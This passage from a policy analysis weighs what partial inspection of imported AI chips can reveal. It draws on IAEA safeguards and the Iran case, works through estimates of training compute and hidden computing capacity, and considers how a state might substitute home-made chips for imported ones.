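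If each home-made chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, training achieves 35 per cent of that speed, and the run lasts 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), each chip contributes about 2.7 × 10^21 operations. Without the imports, the state can use only its 40,000 free chips, for a total of about 1.1 × 10^26 operations. With the imports, it can use all 100,000 home-made chips on the project, for about 2.7 × 10^26.

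| Home-made chips free for the project | Operations in 90 days | Days needed for 2.7 × 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 (no imports) | 1.1 × 10^26 | 225 |
| 70,000 (imports take over half the civilian work) | 1.9 × 10^26 | 129 |
| 100,000 (imports take over all of it) | 2.7 × 10^26 | 90 |

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, released in March 2023. Meta reported using about 3.8 × 10^25 for its largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024. Epoch AI estimated about 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Developers probably used more for the leading models of 2026.

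The state could therefore do about five times the computation used to train GPT-4 in 90 days without any foreign chips. With the imports, it could do a little over half the computation estimated for Grok 4 in the same time. That work would take 225 days without them, a difference that matters a great deal in a race but much less to a government willing to wait. Training methods also improve, so the same number of operations would produce a better model in 2026 than in 2023.

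The imports would probably free fewer chips than the example assumes. Chips used to answer customers' questions in dozens of small data centres are hard to combine for training, because a large run needs fast connections between chips. The state would have to move them to one site and find enough power there, or send newly made chips to the project and leave the old ones in place. Uranium is easier to redirect, since a tonne from any mine can go to any fuel plant.

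The effect of the imports also depends on what the government would have done without them. If it put its secret project first, it would have taken the 60,000 chips from the banks and hospitals anyway, and the imports would only spare it the economic damage. If the banks and hospitals wanted more computing than they had, they might use the imported chips for new work and keep the old ones. Similarly, India's power reactors were running below capacity when foreign fuel arrived, so some of that fuel went into generating extra electricity.

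A foreign chip can free several home-made ones if it is more powerful. About 18,000 of Nvidia's B300s have the same total TPP as 60,000 H100s. A supplier worried about substitution would therefore have to limit the total computing power it sold. In the example, every 10,000 exported H100s could add at most about 2.7 × 10^25 operations to a 90-day run on home-made chips. The supplier could also ask the state to promise not to reassign its own chips. But inspectors could verify that promise only by counting the home-made chips, and the state refused general inspection to avoid that count.

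### What inspectors learn from part of a country

Partial inspection gives outsiders a minimum figure for a country's computing power. If inspectors have counted 60,000 imported chips, other governments know that the country has at least that many and roughly what it uses them for. Trade records alone would show how many chips entered the country but not how many stayed.

The count also gives analysts a baseline for estimating how many chips are at uninspected sites. Suppose the inspected sites draw 84 megawatts for their 60,000 H100s, or 1.4 kilowatts a chip including servers, cooling and networking. Suppose also that analysts estimate from satellite images and grid records that all the country's AI data centres draw 250 megawatts. The other 166 megawatts could supply about 119,000 more H100s. If the 250-megawatt estimate could be off by a quarter either way, the range is about 74,000 to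 163,000 chips.

That range is wide because subtracting the inspected sites leaves the error at about 62 megawatts, which is a quarter of the national total but well over a third of what remains. Home-made chips may also need more electricity for the same work, in which case the estimate would overstate the state's hidden computing power. Even so, the inspected sites show how much electricity a data centre in that country uses per chip, which the analysts would otherwise have to guess.

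The IAEA combines sources in a similar way. It compares what a state reports with other records, such as by checking reported stocks of depleted uranium against a database of radiotherapy machines, which may use the metal as shielding. It also collects news, company announcements and scientific papers in a database that Krawec proposes copying for AI. Software adds new material twice a day and labels it by country and plant, and analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day checking the entries. A government could weaken such a database for AI by no longer publishing the information that would go into it.

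Regular inspection also creates working contacts. The IAEA counted about 150 reports and notifications a year from states with item-specific agreements, as well as telephone calls, letters and discussions during visits. Inspectors learn which officials can answer a question and how carefully a plant keeps its records. But these contacts are unlikely to include the people who run a military project.

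Inspectors also warn when a state shuts them out. Iran is the clearest recent case, although its agreement is comprehensive rather than item-specific. The IAEA (2026) reports that it wrote to Iran on 29 January 2026 about nuclear plants affected by military attacks, warning that without reports and access it would be unable to conclude that Iran had not diverted material. Iran replied four days later that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards legally untenable.

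The agency then drew no conclusion for 2025 about material at several Iranian plants, according to the European Union, and could not verify the highly enriched uranium that Iran had declared earlier. Governments knew which material the agency could no longer vouch for. But they could not tell from Iran's refusal alone whether it had diverted any of it, because Iran gave the war as its reason for refusing.

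An item-specific agreement would give the same kind of warning, but only about the supplied items. A government that intends to misuse imported chips has to evade the inspectors or expel them, and other governments would notice an expulsion. It has no reason to do either if it uses its own chips instead.

### Which AI risks partial inspection can address

Partial inspection is most useful when the concern is about the supplied chips themselves. A supplier that wants to stop smuggling needs to know whether the chips it sold are where they should be, and it can check this without inspecting the buyer's other chips. The same is true if the supplier wants to keep restricted companies from renting the chips, or requires safety tests for models trained on them. Most of the AI systems a country's citizens use may well run on imported chips, so rules on those chips could prevent many ordinary accidents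 even if inspectors had no access to the army's computers.

Partial inspection is also useful in a country that imports nearly all its computing power. If a Gulf state had 100,000 inspected chips and only 5,000 others, the uninspected chips would need about nine years to do the computation Epoch AI estimated for Grok 4. Inspectors who watched the imports would see almost everything that could support a large training run. But they would first need some confidence in the figure of 5,000, which would have to come from trade records, electricity data or intelligence. Smuggled chips could make that figure wrong.

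Partial inspection is much less useful to a government that fears falling behind a rival in building the most capable AI systems. That government needs to know the most computing power its rival could have, but inspectors can establish only a minimum. If the rival has its own chip factories, its uninspected computing power could be several times larger than the inspected part, and would probably include the projects that matter most. Officials might also present a finding of no violations with the imported chips as evidence of restraint, and other governments might then relax without good reason.

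Partial inspection is least informative about military uses that need little computing. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 operations. The 40,000 free chips in the example could repeat that computation in less than three days. If the state already had a general model, perhaps one it had trained on inspected chips and copied, it could adapt the model to military planning with far less computing. If the adaptation took 10^24 operations, those 40,000 chips could finish it in about 20 hours.
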